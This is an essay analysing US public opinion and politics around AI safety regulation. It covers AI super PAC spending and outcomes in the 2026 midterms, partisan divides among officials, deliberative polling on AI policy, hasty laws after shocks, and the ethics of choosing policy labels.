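Some evidence suggests that public support for safety policy is broad but shallow. Jain's headline in *The Argument* says that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care", and far more people offered to sign Battiston and colleagues' petitions than signed them.

Shallow support can make it risky to side with a majority. Consider only the voters who would change their vote over a bill:

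net gain = share in favour × share of them who would switch to you − share opposed × share of them who would switch away

Suppose 70% of voters favour a bill and 4% of them would switch their vote to a legislator who sponsors it. The legislator gains 2.8% of the electorate. If 20% oppose the bill and a fifth of them would switch their vote away, the legislator loses 4%. The sponsor loses votes overall, even though the bill's supporters outnumber its opponents by more than three to one. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI safety policy, but they show why legislators consider more than the percentage of voters who favour a bill.

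The fall in support for the weapons treaty fits the idea that a policy's drawbacks matter, because opponents have an especially vivid argument that an enemy who ignored the treaty would gain an advantage. Even so, 74% still backed the treaty after reading that argument. But a survey gives both sides equal space, while a real campaign might repeat one message for months.

AI can also become a more important issue to the public, as it did in autumn 2026, and people may care more about it when it affects them directly. In Annenberg's survey, 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Data centres can bring noise and higher electricity bills, so opposition to them may be stronger than support for audits of software that few people will ever see.

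### What the 2026 midterms tested

The midterms should have shown what happens when opponents of regulation spend heavily. They spent mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

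The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law, lost the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters were hardly choosing between rules and no rules. Public First also outspent Leading the Future in the race, by about $15 million to $8.1 million on Stan's figures. Both facts weaken the case for treating the loss as a warning to other legislators, as an industry lobbyist might. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

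In the general election, the industry spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race. Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, backing the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" during the campaign.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nine defeats in the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. These results are weaker evidence about AI than they appear, because more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency industry money spent on a single Senate race in Ohio. All nine defeated candidates were also Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, so a general swing against the party could explain the losses. Public First also spent money on a Republican who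 lost in Alabama.

Opponents of regulation barely used the general election to argue their case. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thinks AI companies underestimated how much the public dislikes data centres and AI. They may also have preferred safe seats because, as White argues, it is cheap to buy goodwill from candidates who are going to win anyway. Either way, the election did not properly test the prediction that support would collapse under a determined campaign.

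In Kansas, a group called Alliance for a Better Future ran an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican senator still lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on the race. A larger campaign that tied AI rules to unpopular politicians might do better with Republican voters.

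Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that voters chose restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. These votes are actions rather than survey answers, but measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Voters' stated worries were about water, electricity, land and noise, and someone can vote against a data centre for those reasons without having an opinion about testing advanced AI.

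### Whether the parties will divide

Support for rules would be more vulnerable if it became a party issue. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report one of the few surveys of politicians about this in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. They put the same questions to 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and to another 504 in 2023, after it.

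| Agree that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The 25-point rise among Republicans is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Hatz and colleagues did not find a significant difference between this rise and the nine-point rise among Democrats, though it looks larger, in their main analysis, which used answers on the full five-point scale and corrected for the number of tests. It is safer to conclude that general support rose and that a majority of Republican officials now shared it.

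The survey was a repeated cross-section, so it can't track individual officials. The officials also work in local government, and most thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI soon. Members of Congress, who face national donors and party leaders, may behave differently.

By 2026 the gap between Democrats and Republicans depended on the question. In Annenberg's survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. In the Maryland survey of 2025, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted government tests for decision-making AI. The gap was probably wider in Annenberg's survey because respondents were judging a government led by Donald Trump, while those in the Maryland survey were judging a proposal described without naming a party.

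Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight but still large, only about ten points below the gaps on the economy, inflation and immigration. AI regulation stood out more for the share who thought the two would have done about the same, which was 22% in each party, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thinks either party could still gain if it convinced the public it had the right approach.

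Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races for federal office or state governor. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win. If the party agrees, it will probably run more such advertisements, and Republican voters may start to associate AI rules with Democrats.

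If AI safety policy becomes partisan, opinion could become steadier but support narrower. People give more consistent answers when they know where the parties stand, as Freeder and colleagues found, but some of them become consistent opponents. A legislator who wants durable rules therefore has reason to find sponsors in both parties before voters see the subject as partisan.

### Deliberation before policy

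The political scientist James Fishkin responds to opinions that shift with wording by trying to help people form better ones. *Deliberative polling* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2007) describes a method that surveys a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue using balanced information. An ordinary voter has little reason to study AI policy, because one vote among millions will almost never decide an election. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. Fishkin told democracy.community that deliberation overcomes it by giving each person one voice in a group of ten.

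In a good deliberative poll, researchers also survey a control group twice, with no discussion in between, so they can subtract the effect of news that reached everyone.

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* reports a Norwegian poll in which participants discussed using AI to decide where refugees should live, help people move from welfare to work, and inform parole decisions. After learning about these uses, they became more supportive overall of AI in such decisions. This gives campaigners reason to doubt that a more informed public will be more fearful, although people who support using AI can also support strict rules.

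The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, reports that participants in a forum on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Conditions like these are more useful to someone drafting a law than the percentage of people who feel concerned about AI.

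The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberation on an actual law, Colorado's AI act. It had 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, the gap between participants and controls would have to exceed about nine points nationally, and about 18 points in Colorado, to be distinguishable from chance. Comparing each person's answers before and after would be more precise, but the Colorado sample is still very small for judging what the state's voters would think.

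Studies of deliberation need control groups because people change their answers even without deliberating. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms (2025)* describes a Taiwanese workshop on AI regulation in December 2024. On whether the market should deal with AI's impact on industry, 30% of participants changed their opinion, which the researchers interpret as a sign of entrenched views. In Converse's study, about 35% of people switched sides between interviews with no organised discussion. Without a control group that answered twice but did not take part in the workshop, we can't tell how many of the 30% changed their opinion because of deliberation.

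In *Beyond Polarization (2026)*, the support that people voiced in a discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion later moved, especially when speakers justified their views well. New arguments did not have this extra influence. Participants may have been following good reasons or each other. The link may also arise because a group already moving towards a view will naturally voice more support for it.

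A harder problem is that almost nobody takes part in deliberative polls. If a few hundred people study a bill for a weekend and come to like it, their views can inform a legislator's decision, but the legislator still has to face millions of voters who didn't take part.

Deliberation is also slow, and it would add little where opinion already holds steady when people hear opposing arguments, as it does on government tests. It seems most valuable for questions where wording changes people's answers, such as a ban on more powerful AI, cooperation with other countries, or the division of powers between the federal government and the states.

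### Laws passed after a shock

Hatz and colleagues expect more sudden jumps in support for regulation as AI advances, because support seemed to jump this way in 2023. These jumps give supporters of safety policy an opportunity, since legislators who ignored the subject may suddenly want a bill, and opponents may not want to be seen resisting it.

The officials' survey also shows the danger that an alarmed legislature may agree that it must act on AI but have little idea what to do. General support for regulation rose sharply, but support for particular policies did not change significantly. Each official rated only five of the fifteen policies, which left about 170 answers per policy each year, and a sample of that size could easily miss an increase as large as the one in general support. However, an index that averaged all the policies did not rise significantly either. Just over half of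 the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

One likely result is laws that define AI poorly. In *Prepared remarks* (2025), Colorado's Attorney General warns that a careless definition could burden ordinary software and miss real harms. Citigroup, for example, broke federal credit law by using tools that discriminated against Armenian Americans based on their surnames. Those tools were not AI, so a law limited to systems labeled AI would not have covered them.

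Colorado's act covers algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and healthcare, rather than the chatbots that caused much of the alarm in 2023. Laws like this can quickly come back for revision. Colorado Pols' *AI* (2025) reports that lawmakers planned to "take another crack" at the subject in a special session that August. The federal argument also continued after the Senate's 99–1 vote, and by November pollsters were asking about a similar provision in another bill.

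Revision can be reasonable, because a rule written for the AI of 2024 may need changes two years later. A hasty law can also be too hard to change. Merchant's article mentions Edgewater, Florida, where voters put a ban on data centres into the city's charter, which is usually harder to amend than an ordinary local law. A legislator could reduce both risks by giving a regulator lasting powers to inspect and test AI and setting a date to review the technical thresholds.

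Public support for rules has lasted so far, so there may also be less need to hurry than people assume. Public attention is more likely to fade, and no evidence yet shows that the share of Americans who call AI a priority will stay at its autumn 2026 level. If that share falls, a carefully drafted bill may keep the public's approval but lose the pressure needed to get it through committee.

### Choosing labels strategically

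Anyone who proposes a law has to call it something. "Guardrails", "safety standards" and "government controls" can describe the same rule, but each brings different things to mind. There is often no neutral term, so it is not in itself dishonest for a campaigner to choose the most popular one.

A label becomes dishonest when it leads people to believe something false about the rule. Comparing AI tests to drug trials is fair if the bill requires evidence of safety before release, but misleading if companies only have to fill in a form. The same standard applies to opponents, who can reasonably warn about fifty different sets of state rules if the bill would produce them, but not if the states are copying one another's laws.

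Even an accurate label can work by keeping people from thinking about the other side. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* suggests a test for a related problem, the influence of chatbots on political views. Its researchers had more than 4,000 Americans talk to AI models about subjects from past deliberative polls or, in a control group, about travel. They argue that AI's influence is reassuring if it changes people's views in much the same way as discussion with other citizens did. For labels, the test would be whether people won over by a label would also support the rule after a balanced discussion. This test is demanding, and deliberation can itself go wrong, but it separates labels that help people work out their views from labels that depend on people not looking further.

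A simpler check is whether campaigners are open about their motives. Trippenbach and colleagues published their reasons for recommending messages about jobs and children, which is better than hiding them. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children does not know that its organisers chose the subject partly to build support for limits on advanced AI. The parent still gets what the petition promised if it asks only for child protection, but organisers who later present the signatures as support for a pause in AI development misrepresent what the parent agreed to.

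Strategic framing can also undermine the safety policy it is meant to support. Granulo and colleagues' experiments suggest that a campaign that frightens people about AI's effect on work could raise support for safety rules in polls but reduce people's confidence in the government that has to enforce them.

Politicians and campaigners should meet the same standard when they describe election results. The 40 local votes against data centres are good evidence that many communities do not want the buildings. But those votes were about water and electricity, so a safety group that cites them as a mandate for testing advanced AI is mislabelling them.
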